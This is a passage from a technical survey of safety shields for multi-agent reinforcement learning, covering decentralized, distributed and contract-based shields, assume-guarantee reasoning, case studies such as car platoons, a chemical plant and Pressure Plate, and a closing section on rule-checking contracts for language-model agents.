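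The formula requires the solver to choose one split for each state. If that split omits an action for an agent, the agent's shield must block the action after every observation the agent could make in that state. Each shield must also allow at least one action after every observation. Any solution gives a set of safe shields, and the solver can prove that no solution exists for the given observations. The general problem is undecidable (see the section on supervisors), so finding no solution doesn't rule out shields with a longer memory.

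### What a longer memory adds

Melcer and colleagues gave the shields memory by letting them use the last few observations as well as the current one. They tested this on a 6 × 6 grid where two agents must move at every step and can see only adjacent cells. Each agent has a flashlight that reveals the other agent for one step if it is within five cells, and then needs several steps to recharge. If the light shows nobody nearby, an agent that remembers this can move freely for a short time. The table gives average rewards from random starts.

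| Recharge time | No memory | One earlier observation | Two earlier observations | Centralized shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| 4 steps | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| 5 steps | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 |

Unshielded agents earned more reward than those with independent shields but collided five to seven times per 100 episodes. Giving the shields memory of earlier observations recovered much of the lost reward, especially when the flashlight took longer to recharge, but slowed synthesis. Splitting the shield took less than 0.1 seconds without memory, 3 seconds with one earlier observation and 273 seconds with two, as the number of variables in the formula rose from about 15,000 to 26 million. On a 10 × 10 grid with a recharge time of four steps, shields with memory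 of one earlier observation kept agents safe, but the agents' average reward was −55, compared with 50 without shields.

The range of splits the solver may choose from probably also affects how well the agents perform. An earlier version of the work, *Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024), describes a formula that accepts any safe split, including needlessly strict ones. With a recharge time of three steps and no memory, agents with independent shields earned −0.6 in that version and 65.4 in the full paper, while agents with a centralized shield earned about the same in both.

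In Yang and Yoshida's method, an engineer describes which joint states are safe at each stage, and a program compiles this description into a centralized shield. Each agent's shield then tracks every state the centralized shield might be in, given what that agent has observed, and allows only actions that are permitted in all of those states. This works even for some agents that observe nothing, because their shields can follow an agreed sequence of moves by counting steps.

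But their shields can run out of allowed actions. In tests on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, two agents chose at random from their allowed actions. The agents collided in 73% of runs without shields and in none with them. When agents could see two cells away, both reached their targets in 93% of runs. When the agents could see nothing, the shields ran out of actions in 33% of runs, and the agents reached their targets in 30%. A stricter description prevented these failures but mostly kept the agents in place, so they reached their targets in about 5% of runs. Yang and Yoshida's tool therefore computes the best-case and worst-case probability of such a failure before deployment, whatever policies the agents follow.

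### Learning the split from collisions

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use neither the model nor the centralized shield. A neural network for each agent scores that agent's actions from 0 to 1, and the shield allows those that score above 0.5. If a joint action turns out to be unsafe, training lowers the score of at least one agent's action in it. The agents learn who should give way instead of following an order fixed in advance. Each network scales its scores so that the agent's highest-scoring action always gets a 1, which ensures that every agent has at least one allowed action.

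In a grid task and two layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, the number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero during training. But the agents have to collide to learn what is unsafe, and nothing guarantees that the finished shields are correct. The method also assumes that every state has a safe action, so it doesn't yet cover tasks with momentum, where a particle may already be moving too fast to avoid a collision.

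## Local shields that rely on other agents in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute each agent's shield from a small model of what that agent observes, without building the centralized shield that Melcer and colleagues' method has to split. Where the small model is not enough, the agent may rely on obligations, which are local requirements that other agents' shields enforce. The engineer puts the agents in a fixed order, and each agent may rely only on the obligations of agents before it.

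### Projecting the model

A state of the full system is a list of variables, and agent $i$ observes some of them. Write $prj_i(s)$ for the part of state $s$ that agent $i$ observes, and $a[i]$ for its own part of the joint action $a$. The states of the projected model are agent $i$'s possible observations, and its transitions are

$$T_i = \{\, (prj_i(s),\ a[i],\ prj_i(s')) : (s, a, s') \in T \,\}.$$

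An action can lead from one observation to another if it can do so in at least one full state that fits the first observation and for at least one choice of actions by the other agents.

The other agents therefore become part of the environment. In the platoon, the car ahead may brake, coast or accelerate, so each action of the car behind it has three possible successor states. A car observes two speeds and one gap, so its model has a million states if each variable takes 100 values. The full model of ten cars has ten speeds and nine gaps, which gives 10³⁸ states.

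Every run of the full system, reduced to what agent $i$ observes, is also a run of the projected model. The projected model usually has extra runs because it does not track hidden variables between steps. For example, a hidden battery in this model can be flat at one step and full at the next. The extra runs can make the shield stricter but never unsafe.

The local shields use only the current observation. Shields with memory could allow more actions, as in the flashlight experiments, but the best decisions under partial observation can require unlimited memory.

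### Projecting the requirement

The requirement also has to be reduced to what the agent observes, and the obvious way of doing this is unsafe. Take again the two agents that may each stay at position 0 or move to position 1, but must not both move. Each agent observes only its own position. The ordinary projection counts an observation as safe if at least one full state that fits it is safe. The restricted projection requires all of them to be safe:

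$$\overline{prj}_i(\phi) = \{\, o : \text{every state } s \text{ with } prj_i(s) = o \text{ lies in } \phi \,\}.$$

The table applies both to agent 1.

| Agent 1's position | Full states that fit | Ordinary projection | Restricted projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) and (0,1), both safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | (1,0), safe, and (1,1), unsafe | safe | unsafe |

Both agents' shields may allow a move under the ordinary projection, so the agents can reach (1,1), but both shields allow only "stay" under the restricted projection.

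The two projections agree whenever the requirement depends only on variables the agent observes. For example, they agree when a car measures the gap ahead and its requirement is a limit on that gap. It therefore helps to give each agent a requirement it can check with its own sensors.

### Combining the local shields

Let the requirement be $\phi = \phi_1 \cap \dots \cap \phi_n$, with one part for each agent. Agent $i$'s local shield $\nabla_i$ restricts only that agent's own action, so in the full system it allows every joint action whose $i$-th part it accepts. The combined shield allows the joint actions that pass every local shield:

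$$\nabla(s) = \{\, a : a[i] \in \nabla_i(prj_i(s)) \text{ for every agent } i \,\}.$$

Brorholt and colleagues call this a distributed shield. They prove that it enforces $\phi$ in the full system if the combination exists and each $\nabla_i$ enforces the restricted projection of $\phi_i$ in agent $i$'s projected model.

To see why, suppose a run under the distributed shield reached a state $s$ outside $\phi_i$. Reducing this run to agent $i$'s observations would give a run of the projected model that agent $i$'s local shield allows and that contains an observation fitting $s$. The restricted projection excludes every such observation, so the local shield would have failed in its own model.

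The combination exists if there is always at least one joint action that every local shield allows. Shields for separate requirements may leave no allowed action because they all restrict the same action, as the drone's shields did at the ridge. Here each shield restricts a different agent's action, so the agents' separate choices can be combined unless the system rules out some joint actions.

The usual obstacle is that no local shield exists. Suppose three cars drive in a line, the environment controls the lead car, and every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres. An engineer might make the middle car responsible for the gaps ahead and behind. In the middle car's projected model, the environment also controls the rear car, so the rear car may stop while the lead car drives off. Once these two are more than 400 metres apart, at least one gap exceeds 200 metres wherever the middle car is.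 The winning region is therefore empty, even if the middle car can measure both gaps.

In reality the rear car would have a shield too, and would keep up. The projection discards this information.

### The ordered rule

Assumptions about other agents can restore the missing information. The engineer numbers the agents and writes an obligation $\phi_i$ for each, so that together the obligations imply the global requirement. Agent $i$ may assume $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_{i-1}$. Its model is built by deleting from the full model every transition that the most permissive shield for those earlier obligations would block, then projecting the rest. If each agent has a local shield that enforces the restricted projection of its own obligation in its model, and the combination of these shields exists, then the distributed shield enforces the global requirement.

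The definition mentions a joint shield for the earlier obligations, but nobody has to compute it. A shield that is safe in a model is still safe if some of the model's transitions never occur. The agent's model may therefore contain extra transitions, as long as it includes every transition that the earlier obligations permit. An engineer can write such a model directly, with the earlier obligations built in as facts such as "this supply pipe never runs dry".

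Of the three cars, the rear car comes first in the order. It must keep the gap ahead of it between 0 and 200 metres. It observes both speeds and the gap, and it can meet this obligation whatever the middle car does. The middle car may then assume that the gap behind it stays safe, so its obligation covers only the gap ahead.

### Why the order prevents circular reasoning

The proof is by induction on the order of the agents. Agent 1 assumes nothing, so its shield enforces $\phi_1$ in the full system by the argument for the combination theorem. Now suppose the shields of agents 1 to $i-1$ together enforce their obligations. Agent $i$'s shield enforces $\phi_i$ in the model restricted by the most permissive shield for those obligations. At run time, the earlier agents use their own local shields, but the most permissive shield allows everything that any correct shield allows, so every transition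 in the real system is also in the restricted model. Removing transitions can't create an unsafe run, so $\phi_i$ also holds in the real system.

Without an order, this argument has no first step. In the earlier example, two agents must not both be at position 1. Suppose each agent can now observe both positions but still chooses its move alone, and both have the obligation "never reach (1,1)". The table shows what their shields allow at the start under three sets of assumptions.

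| Assumptions | Agent 1 may | Agent 2 may | Can they reach (1,1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither relies on the other | stay | stay | no |
| agent 2 relies on agent 1 | stay | stay or move | no |
| each relies on the other | stay or move | stay or move | yes |

In the last row, each agent's model omits the joint move to (1,1) because the other agent is supposed to prevent it, so each shield allows its agent to move. Each obligation would hold if the other held, but both fail in the same step.

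The second row follows the ordered rule. Agent 1's shield has to work whatever agent 2 does, so it forbids the move, and agent 2 can then move freely. The order plays the same role as the right of way in Melcer and colleagues' method.

### Synthesis times for the platoon

The table lists the times from the first section alongside the time for a platoon of ten cars. The environment controls the lead car in every case.

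| Shield | Cars | Largest permitted gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| centralized | 3 | 200 m | under 3% done after 12 hours |
| centralized | 3 | 50 m | 78 minutes |
| distributed | 3 | 50 m | 3 seconds |
| distributed | 10 | 200 m | 6.5 seconds |

The centralized shield would have taken more than 400 hours at the rate in the first row. The distributed shield was about 1,500 times faster with the shorter gap. Ten cars take no longer than three because every controlled car again uses the same local shield.

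Because all the cars use the same shield, the platoon barely tests the ordered rule. The rear car comes first in the order, so its shield can't rely on any other agent. The other cars use that same shield, so they don't rely on assumptions either. The simple combination theorem is enough once each car is responsible only for the gap ahead. The engineer's main contribution was deciding which car is responsible for which gap.

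The distributed shield forbids some safe behaviour. A centralized shield could let two cars drive very close together, because it could make both brake at once. A local shield has to leave enough room for the car ahead to brake without warning.

### A chemical plant that needs assumptions

In the second case study, ten production units supply one another and two consumers, A and B, whose demand rises and falls periodically. Each unit has a storage tank and three inlets. Its agent can open or close the inlets every half second but can't close the outlets. The flow through an open pipe varies at random between 2.15 and 3.15 litres a second. Material from other units is free, while material from outside suppliers has a price that changes over time. Each agent observes only the volume in its own tank and a shared timer.

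Every tank must stay below 50 litres, and units 9 and 10 must also never run empty, so that the consumers always get what they need. Unit 9 can't guarantee this alone, because only one of its inlets comes from an outside supplier, which may deliver as little as 2.15 litres a second. Consumer A's demand can reach the flow of two pipes, or 6.3 litres a second. If the other inlets ran dry, even a full tank could be empty after about 12 seconds. With all three inlets flowing, the unit receives at least 6.45 litres a second, which just covers that demand.

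Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every unit to keep its volume between 0 and 50 litres. For units 1 to 8, this is stricter than the global requirement, which would let them run empty. Units 1 to 3, which buy from outside suppliers, need no assumptions. Units 4 and 5 assume that units 1 to 3 never run empty, and the pattern continues through units 9 and 10.

By a rough calculation, these shields must keep at least one inlet open below 3.15 litres, because two outlets can drain that much in half a second with all inlets closed. They must keep at least one inlet closed above about 45.3 litres, because three open inlets can add about 4.7 litres if nobody draws material.

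The units need only two kinds of shield, one for units with a single outlet and one for units with two. Computing both took less than a second, while a centralized shield was infeasible to compute. The drawback of the local shields is that every unit must always hold some material, whereas a centralized shield could let unit 4 run empty whenever the units it supplies have enough stored.

### Training the agents one after another

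When several agents learn at the same time, each one's environment keeps changing as the others change their policies. Cascading learning avoids this by training the agents in sequence. Agent $i$ depends on agent $j$ if a change in agent $j$'s policy alone can change the probability of what agent $i$ observes. The algorithm draws a graph of these dependencies and repeats three steps:

1. It picks an agent that depends on no untrained agent.
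2. It trains this agent alone, while the untrained agents act at random and the trained ones follow their finished policies.
3. It fixes the new policy and removes the agent from the graph.

If every remaining agent depends on another untrained agent, the graph contains a cycle and the algorithm stops with an error.

Shields can remove such cycles. In the chemical plant, a supplier depends on unit 9, which drains the supplier's tank when it takes material. Without shields, unit 9 would also depend on the supplier, whose tank might run dry. The shields guarantee that the tank never runs dry, so the supplier's policy no longer affects unit 9. The algorithm can therefore train unit 10 first, then unit 9, and so on down to unit 1. The obligations follow the reverse order, starting with unit 1.

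The same reversal occurs in the platoon. A car's observations depend on the cars ahead, so training starts with the car directly behind the lead car. Without shields, a car could be hit from behind, so it would also depend on the car behind it.

If the graph has no cycles, an agent's observations have the same distribution in training as when all the finished policies run together. An agent trained earlier does not need retraining when later agents learn.

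Brorholt and colleagues also prove that the finished policies are Pareto optimal, which means that no change lowers one agent's expected cost without raising another's. The proof assumes that training finds each agent's best policy and that this policy is unique. Under these assumptions, if several policies are changed, the cost rises for whichever of the agents whose policies changed was trained first. That agent's cost depends only on its own policy and those of agents trained before it. The earlier agents' policies are unchanged, and the agent's old policy was the only best one.

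Learning algorithms seldom guarantee that they find the best policy. A Pareto-optimal result also may not minimize the total cost, because each agent minimizes only its own. For example, a car that brakes and accelerates sharply to stay close to the car ahead lowers its own cost, but may force all the cars behind it to keep larger gaps.

### Comparison with joint learning and MAPPO

The experiments compared cascading learning with two alternatives. One was a joint policy that picks the actions of all agents and uses the same distributed shield. The other was MAPPO, a widely used deep learning algorithm for several agents, which had no shield and received a penalty for every step in an unsafe state. The researchers doubled the penalty, starting from 100, until safety began to get worse, which gave penalties of 1,600 for the platoon and 25,600 for the plant. They repeated each experiment ten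 times and measured costs over 1,000 episodes.

In the platoon, a car's cost is the sum of the gaps it observes during a 100-second episode. The lead car brakes, coasts or accelerates with equal probability at speeds between 0 and 10 metres a second, and above 10 it brakes half the time. A policy can learn to exploit these odds, but the shield must account for all three actions. In the plant, the cost is the price of material from outside suppliers. The table gives the lowest costs.

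| Method | Shield | Platoon of ten cars | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| joint policy | yes | slightly below 71,871 | 292 |
| cascading learning | yes | 26,435 | 172 |
| MAPPO | no | 16,854 | 291 |

Cars that act at random have an average cost of 71,871, so the joint policy learned almost nothing in the platoon. Nine cars with three actions each have 19,683 joint actions, which probably explains why more training did not help. If the cost is the sum of the gaps measured once a second, cascading learning reduced the average gap from about 80 metres to 29.

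The best MAPPO policy reduced it to about 19 metres, but its cars drove so close together that they risked a crash. MAPPO's results also varied widely between repetitions. Many of its platoon policies still had a cost above 100,000 at the end of training, mostly because of penalties, and a significant share of its episodes still contained violations. Cascading learning produced similar policies across repetitions and needed far less training.

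The comparison with the joint policy is better controlled, because both methods used the same shield and learning software. MAPPO had no shield, differed from cascading learning in its algorithm and its use of neural networks, and ran with default settings. Neither case study tested MAPPO with a shield, so the results don't show how much of the difference is due to the shield and how much to training the agents in sequence.

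### Finding the obligations

The synthesis times don't include the work of finding the obligations, which Brorholt and colleagues did by hand and describe as an art. There are often natural choices, such as the parts of the global requirement in the platoon. But in the plant, someone had to notice that units 1 to 8 need a lower limit that isn't in the global requirement. Brorholt and colleagues suggest automating the search by trial and error, for example with a genetic algorithm.

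If an agent has no local shield, the engineer can look for a missing obligation by finding the environment moves that defeat the agent in the safety game and checking who controls them. Unit 9 fails when its suppliers run dry, so the suppliers need an obligation that forbids this and must come earlier in the order. If no shielded agent controls the move, an obligation can't prevent it. For example, a human driver behind a controlled car has no obligation to keep a distance, so the requirement for that gap has to be dropped or weakened.

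Both case studies used discretized state spaces, and Brorholt and colleagues left continuous systems for later work. Brorholt's thesis, presented in *Personal Website of Astrid Horn Brorholt*, includes this method and one for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Brorholt states there that the thesis's methods can be combined. Combining them may weaken the guarantee. In an earlier paper listed on the website, Brorholt and colleagues built a finite model of these mixed systems from samples of their behaviour. This gave strong statistical evidence of safety but no proof.

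Some systems have no suitable order. If a pipe led from unit 9 back to unit 4, and neither could keep its tank from running empty without the other's supply, each would need the other's obligation first. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* removes the need for an order by checking all the obligations together, and automates part of the search for them.

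## Local shields that rely on one another mutually

An engineer who can't find a suitable order could let every agent assume that all the others keep their obligations. But two agents may then both violate their obligations, with each violation permitted because the other makes the agent's assumption false, as in the two-agent example.

### When circular assumptions are sound

Maier, in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, gives a short counterexample to unrestricted circular reasoning. Suppose system 1 satisfies property $p_1$ if $p_2$ holds, and system 2 satisfies $p_2$ if $p_1$ holds. This does not guarantee that both properties hold when the systems run together. For example, let both properties be "the alarm never sounds", and suppose neither system prevents the alarm from sounding. Each premise then amounts to "if the alarm never sounds, it never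 sounds", which is true even though the alarm can sound.

The reasoning is sound if an agent can break its obligation only after another agent has already broken one. Suppose two chemical tanks supply each other. Both start with material, and each stays non-empty through a step if the other was non-empty when the step began. Neither tank can run dry first, and they can't run dry together, so both always contain material. In the two-agent example, by contrast, both agents break their obligations in the same step, with no earlier violation. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications*, therefore require a guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption it depends on.

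This remedy doesn't carry over to liveness. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) gives an example in which two processes each control one wire. If both wires start at 0 and each process keeps its own wire at 0 as long as the other wire is at 0, both wires stay at 0. Suppose instead that each process must eventually set its wire to 1 if the other wire eventually becomes 1. Two processes that copy each other's wire meet this requirement, yet both wires may stay at 0 forever. Induction over time fails here because there is no moment at which either process has violated its requirement.

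Maier proves that, even for safety, a circular rule can't be both sound and complete if each of its checks concerns only one of the systems. A sound circular method must therefore miss some correct designs or examine the systems together.

### Certifying a whole contract at once

In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli examine the systems together. They start from a global safety formula $\Phi$ and a candidate contract $\langle \varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n \rangle$ with one obligation per agent. Each agent may rely on all the other agents' obligations. A program certifies the contract as follows:

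1. It compiles each obligation into an automaton with error states.
2. It forms the product of the environment and all the automata. A product state $x = (s, q_1, \dots, q_n)$ records the environment's state and the progress of every obligation.
3. It discards every product state that contains an error. It then repeatedly discards states that have no non-empty Cartesian action set whose joint actions all lead back into the remaining states.
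4. It checks that every run satisfying all the obligations also satisfies $\Phi$, and that the initial state is still there.
5. In each remaining state it picks one suitable Cartesian set $R_1(x) \times \dots \times R_n(x)$ and gives agent $i$ the set $R_i(x)$ as its mask.

The third step computes a greatest fixed point, the largest set $W$ of error-free states that satisfies

$$W = \{\, x : \text{some } R_1 \times \dots \times R_n \neq \emptyset \text{ has } \mathrm{Post}(x, a) \subseteq W \text{ for every } a \text{ in it} \,\},$$

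where $\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$ is the set of possible successors of $x$ under the joint action $a$. If several Cartesian sets qualify, the program picks the one that leaves the agents the most individual actions in total.

The soundness proof is by induction on time. The initial state lies in $W$ by the fourth step. If the state at time $t$ lies in $W$ and every agent picks an action from its mask, the joint action belongs to the chosen Cartesian set, so every possible successor lies in $W$. Therefore no automaton enters an error state, so all the obligations hold, and together they imply $\Phi$. The proof does not assume that another agent keeps its promise, because the program has checked all the promises in the same computation.

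That computation is still joint, because a single safe joint action is already a Cartesian set with one action per agent, which makes $W$ exactly the winning region of the ordinary joint game for the obligations. Certifying a contract therefore takes about as much work as computing a centralized shield for it, and the obligations' automata make the product larger. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this product by using an order, which let them shield a platoon of ten cars. Adalat and colleagues' experiments use a platoon of three cars, two of them controlled, with speeds of at most 2 and gaps below 20.

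The resulting masks also remain Cartesian, so in the two-agent example only one agent can move under each contract. Compared with splitting a centralized shield, the method adds a choice among many splits, which the agents can base on reward.

### What certification leaves open

Each agent must also be able to work out its own mask. Adalat and colleagues call a shield mask-identifiable for an agent if the agent can compute its current mask from the contract in force and its own history of observations, without knowing the other agents' masks. Their definition of a certified contract doesn't include this condition, and their algorithm for building a library of contracts doesn't test it, so an engineer has to check it separately. A contract may pass certification even though an agent can't follow it, because the agent's masks for two states it can't tell apart have no action in common.

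Another theorem concerns reward. Let $\pi^*$ be a best safe policy that picks one joint action in each state, and let $J$ be the team's expected return. If some contract in the certified library allows every action that $\pi^*$ takes, then

$$\max_{C \text{ in the library}} \; \max_{\pi \text{ allowed by } C} J(\pi) = J(\pi^*).$$

This holds because any policy that a certified contract allows is safe, so it can't earn more than $\pi^*$, and one of the contracts allows $\pi^*$.

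It is hard to ensure that the library contains such a contract. A contract that prescribes the action of $\pi^*$ in every state would suffice, but writing it requires knowing $\pi^*$. In the experiments, the program searched a capped number of candidates built from very short formulas, so the library was not guaranteed to contain a suitable one. Even when the library contains a suitable contract, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will learn $\pi^*$.

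### Holding a door open

One of the test tasks, Pressure Plate, has two holders and a runner on a small grid. The runner has to pass two doors to reach a goal, and each door is open only while its holder stands on a plate. The safety rule is that until someone reaches the goal, a runner who is in or beyond a door must have an open way back:

$$\Phi = G \bigwedge_{k} \big( (\neg Z \wedge (I_k \vee A_k)) \to B_k \big).$$

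Here $Z$ means that someone has reached the goal. $I_k$ means that the runner is in door $k$, $A_k$ means that the runner is past it, and $B_k$ means that the runner can get back to the near side.

A shield that must work whatever the holders do has to keep the runner away from both doors, because a holder could step off its plate at any time. Under the contract $\langle G H_0, G H_1, \Phi \rangle$, the runner's shield can instead assume $G H_0$ and $G H_1$, where $H_k$ means that holder $k$ hasn't abandoned its plate before the goal. The runner's obligation is $\Phi$ itself, so the contract implies $\Phi$. The table shows the effect at one door.

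| Situation | Holder may | Runner may, with the contract | Runner may, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder on its way, door closed | walk freely | wait outside | wait outside |
| Holder on the plate, door open | only stay | enter | wait outside |
| Runner past the door | only stay | go on or return | never gets this far |

The holders' promises matter because the program picks the Cartesian set with the most individual actions. A holder on its plate has one action that stays and four that leave, and the runner must not enter in the same step as the holder leaves. If the contract left out the promises, the program could keep the holder in place and allow the runner all five actions, for a total of six, or allow the holder all five and block only the runner's entering move, for a total of nine. It would pick the second set, and the runner would keep waiting. The holder's promise rules out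 that set.

The example doesn't need mutual reliance, though. A holder can stay on its plate whatever the runner does, so the ordered rule would also work with the holders first and the runner last.

A better case is Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents must load a heavy food item in the same step and a failed attempt is a violation. If each agent's obligation is "my attempts never fail", no order of the agents permits loading, because the first agent can't ensure success alone. A joint computation can find the Cartesian set in which both agents must load. An engineer could also rewrite the obligations as promises about actions, such as "load whenever both of us are next to the food". Each agent can keep that promise by itself, so an order can then permit loading.

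### Results on six tasks

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithms on six tasks with two or three learning agents each. Three of the tasks are Pressure Plate, Level-Based Foraging and the car platoon. The other three involve trains that must avoid deadlock on a single track (Flatland), agents that draw routes across a grid (Connector) and warehouse robots (RWARE). In the table, "ordinary shields" are independent shields that must be safe whatever the other agents do.

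| Task | Candidates considered | Certified | Certified and stricter than $\Phi$ | Do ordinary shields exist for $\Phi$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 12,001 | 22 | 1 | yes |
| Connector | 4,097 | 81 | 1 | no |
| Flatland | 4,097 | 337 | 2 | yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | 4,097 | 390 | 1 | yes |
| Pressure Plate | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| RWARE | 1,369 | 16 | 0 | no |

Connector has no ordinary shields because an agent's reserved route must stay clear, but the agent can't force a teammate off it. In the warehouse, a robot must not block another that is carrying a requested shelf, and whether it does depends on what both robots do in the same step. Contract shields exist for both tasks.

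Of the 847 certified contracts, only six require more than $\Phi$. None of these six is a warehouse contract, so the joint computation made the warehouse shields possible without any extra promise. The search therefore produced few contracts in which an agent gives up some freedom to help another, which is the kind that motivates the method.

Where ordinary shields exist, agents with contract shields earned more reward than those with ordinary shields and approached the reward of a centralized policy with a shield. For Pressure Plate, the ordinary baseline barred the runner from the doors. The 15 algorithms tested did not include Melcer and colleagues' way of splitting a centralized shield or Brorholt and colleagues' ordered rule, so the experiments don't show whether agents earn more reward with contract shields than with either of these methods.

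Training took about as long with contract shields as with ordinary ones. For example, one learning algorithm took 0.73 hours on the platoon with contract shields and 0.77 hours with ordinary ones. These times exclude building the library, which requires solving the joint products.

### Choosing a contract during training

The agents choose among certified contracts by treating them as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. They train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes and record the average return. After trying every contract once, they pick the one with the highest value of

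$$\hat\mu_C + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log(1 + N)}{N_C}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_C$ is the average return under contract $C$, $N_C$ is the count of blocks spent on it, and $N$ is the larger of the total count and 1. The second term favours contracts with few recent trials. Old returns soon become misleading because the agents keep improving. After every block, the program therefore multiplies all counts and summed returns by 0.95.

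With a large library, this discount may keep the agents exploring for too long. The total count levels off at 20, so a contract last tried 100 blocks ago has a bonus of about 23 when $\beta = 1$. In Flatland, where a train receives a reward of 5 for arriving, that bonus probably outweighs any difference in return between contracts. The agents would then keep cycling through the 337 contracts instead of settling on a good one. For Level-Based Foraging, Adalat and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 to avoid returning repeatedly to contracts with low rewards.

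The agents switch contracts only between episodes, because each certificate covers only runs that begin in the contract's initial state. Suppose they switched mid-episode, while the runner was past a door, to a contract that keeps the runner outside and leaves the holders free. The current state would lie outside the new contract's winning region, where the new shield is undefined, and a holder that walked away would trap the runner.

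All agents also have to switch contracts together, because two agents following different contracts might both take the right of way. The agents therefore communicate at the end of a block to agree on the next contract. They don't need to communicate during an episode if their masks are identifiable. Any sequence of certified contracts is safe under these conditions, even if the bandit chooses badly.

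### Negotiating contracts without a joint product

*Assume-Guarantee Distributed Synthesis* (Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) finds contracts by negotiation, without building the joint state space. Each system has its own requirement and observes only its own state and the other system's outputs. For each system in turn, the algorithm looks for an assumption about the other that would make the requirement achievable, and adds it to the other's guarantees. It stops when both systems can meet their requirements and guarantees under the current assumptions.

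In their example, two systems share a bus and each must send one packet within four cycles, but transmission fails if both send at once. The algorithm first finds that system 0 can succeed if system 1 never transmits after the second cycle. To guarantee this and still send its own packet, system 1 needs system 0 to be silent in the second cycle. These two guarantees are enough, since system 1 can send in the second cycle and system 0 afterwards.

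The contracts cover only safety promises, and a system may break its guarantee only after the other has broken the assumption. The same condition made the two tanks safe, and the proof uses the same induction. The systems never reveal their strategies, and each can later change its controller as long as it still meets its contract.

The method is incomplete, as Maier's theorem would suggest. The underlying problem is also undecidable, so the negotiation may never end. There may also be no single weakest assumption to ask for. Suppose one system must choose heads or tails at every turn, and a second system must make the same choice without having seen it. Any fixed sequence of choices by the second system would be a sufficient assumption, and none of these assumptions is weaker than the rest. Majumdar and colleagues use only behaviour that all the weakest assumptions permit. Here the assumptions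 share no behaviour, so this approach finds no usable assumption, although the systems could agree on "always heads". *Agnes*, the tool from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems that implements the method, supports only two systems.

*Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems (Full Version)* (2021) synthesizes each process's guarantee together with its strategy, so the user doesn't have to supply assumptions. MPI-SWS's *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Distributed Supervisory Control* describes how Mainhardt and Schmuck extended negotiation to supervisors for discrete-event systems.

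### Templates for goals that need cooperation

*Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) covers negotiation over liveness as well as safety. The two players take turns and observe the whole state. In one example, robot 1 in a factory must keep collecting material from a cell where robot 2 could stand forever. Robot 1 needs robot 2 to keep leaving the cell, but the timing and route don't matter.

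A strategy template expresses such requirements as rules about individual moves. The rules forbid some moves, allow others only finitely often, and require the player to choose from certain groups of moves infinitely often if it keeps getting the opportunity. One template describes infinitely many strategies, which is useful because liveness requirements may have no most permissive shield.

For each player, the algorithm computes a template for that player's moves and an assumption template for the other player's moves. The assumption templates come from *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023). They must be strong enough for the player to win, must be possible for the other player to follow, and must not exclude any run in which the player meets its objective.

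The algorithm then combines each player's own template with what the other player assumes about that player. A conflict arises, for example, if the only available move is one that the player must make infinitely often but may make only finitely often. Finding conflicts takes linear time because the algorithm can check each position separately. If it finds one, it changes both objectives to also require that the players stay in positions where both can still win and eventually avoid the positions with conflicts, and then recomputes the templates.

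Circularity does no harm here because the promises are unconditional. Write $A_i$ for player $i$'s assumption about the other player, $G_i$ for its guarantee and $\Phi_i$ for its objective. Each player must be able to achieve

$$G_i \wedge (A_i \Rightarrow \Phi_i)$$

against any opponent. The objective may depend on the other player's help, but the guarantee may not. If both players keep their guarantees, both assumptions hold, and so do both objectives. The processes that copy each other's wire fail this test, because neither sets its wire to 1 unless the other does.

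The negotiation always ends, and it finds a solution whenever the players could succeed by cooperating. Its running time grows at most with the sixth power of the number of positions. But each position describes both players, so this method also needs a joint model. Anand and colleagues tested their tool CoSMo against Agnes on 120 problems with two robots in a maze, excluding problems that crashed Agnes. CoSMo solved all but two, which have no solution. Agnes wrongly reported that dozens of solvable problems had no solution, and it failed to finish within five minutes on about 13% of the 120. When Agnes found a solution, it was usually faster than CoSMo.

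### Contracts for language-model agents

*VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) applies mutual contracts to panels of language models that answer questions together. The system turns each step of an agent's reasoning into a structured record, and a verifier checks it against up to five rules, such as not contradicting an established fact and not violating the task's hard constraints. If a step fails, the shield generates alternatives and picks the best one that passes. If none passes, the agent abstains.

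Let $A_j$ be what agent $j$ assumes about the others' messages, and $G_j$ what its own shield guarantees. The contract must meet three conditions: each $A_j$ implies $G_j$, all the guarantees together imply all the assumptions, and all the guarantees together imply a global invariant. As plain logic, the first two conditions are the circular rule that Maier's counterexample refutes, since both hold if all the assumptions and guarantees are false. Zhang and colleagues rely on induction over synchronized rounds to avoid this circularity. This can work if the assumptions hold at the start and the guarantees in each round establish the assumptions for the next. They don't write out the induction, and they describe their contribution as a system design rather than a complete formal proof.

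The construction guarantees only that an agent never executes a step that the verifier has rejected under that agent's rules. The verifier may still miss a problem, and the shield enforces a rule only if it has enough weight in the agent's estimated values. An agent that appears to care little about safety may therefore have a shield without the safety rule. A designer who wants a global safety guarantee should make that rule compulsory for every agent.

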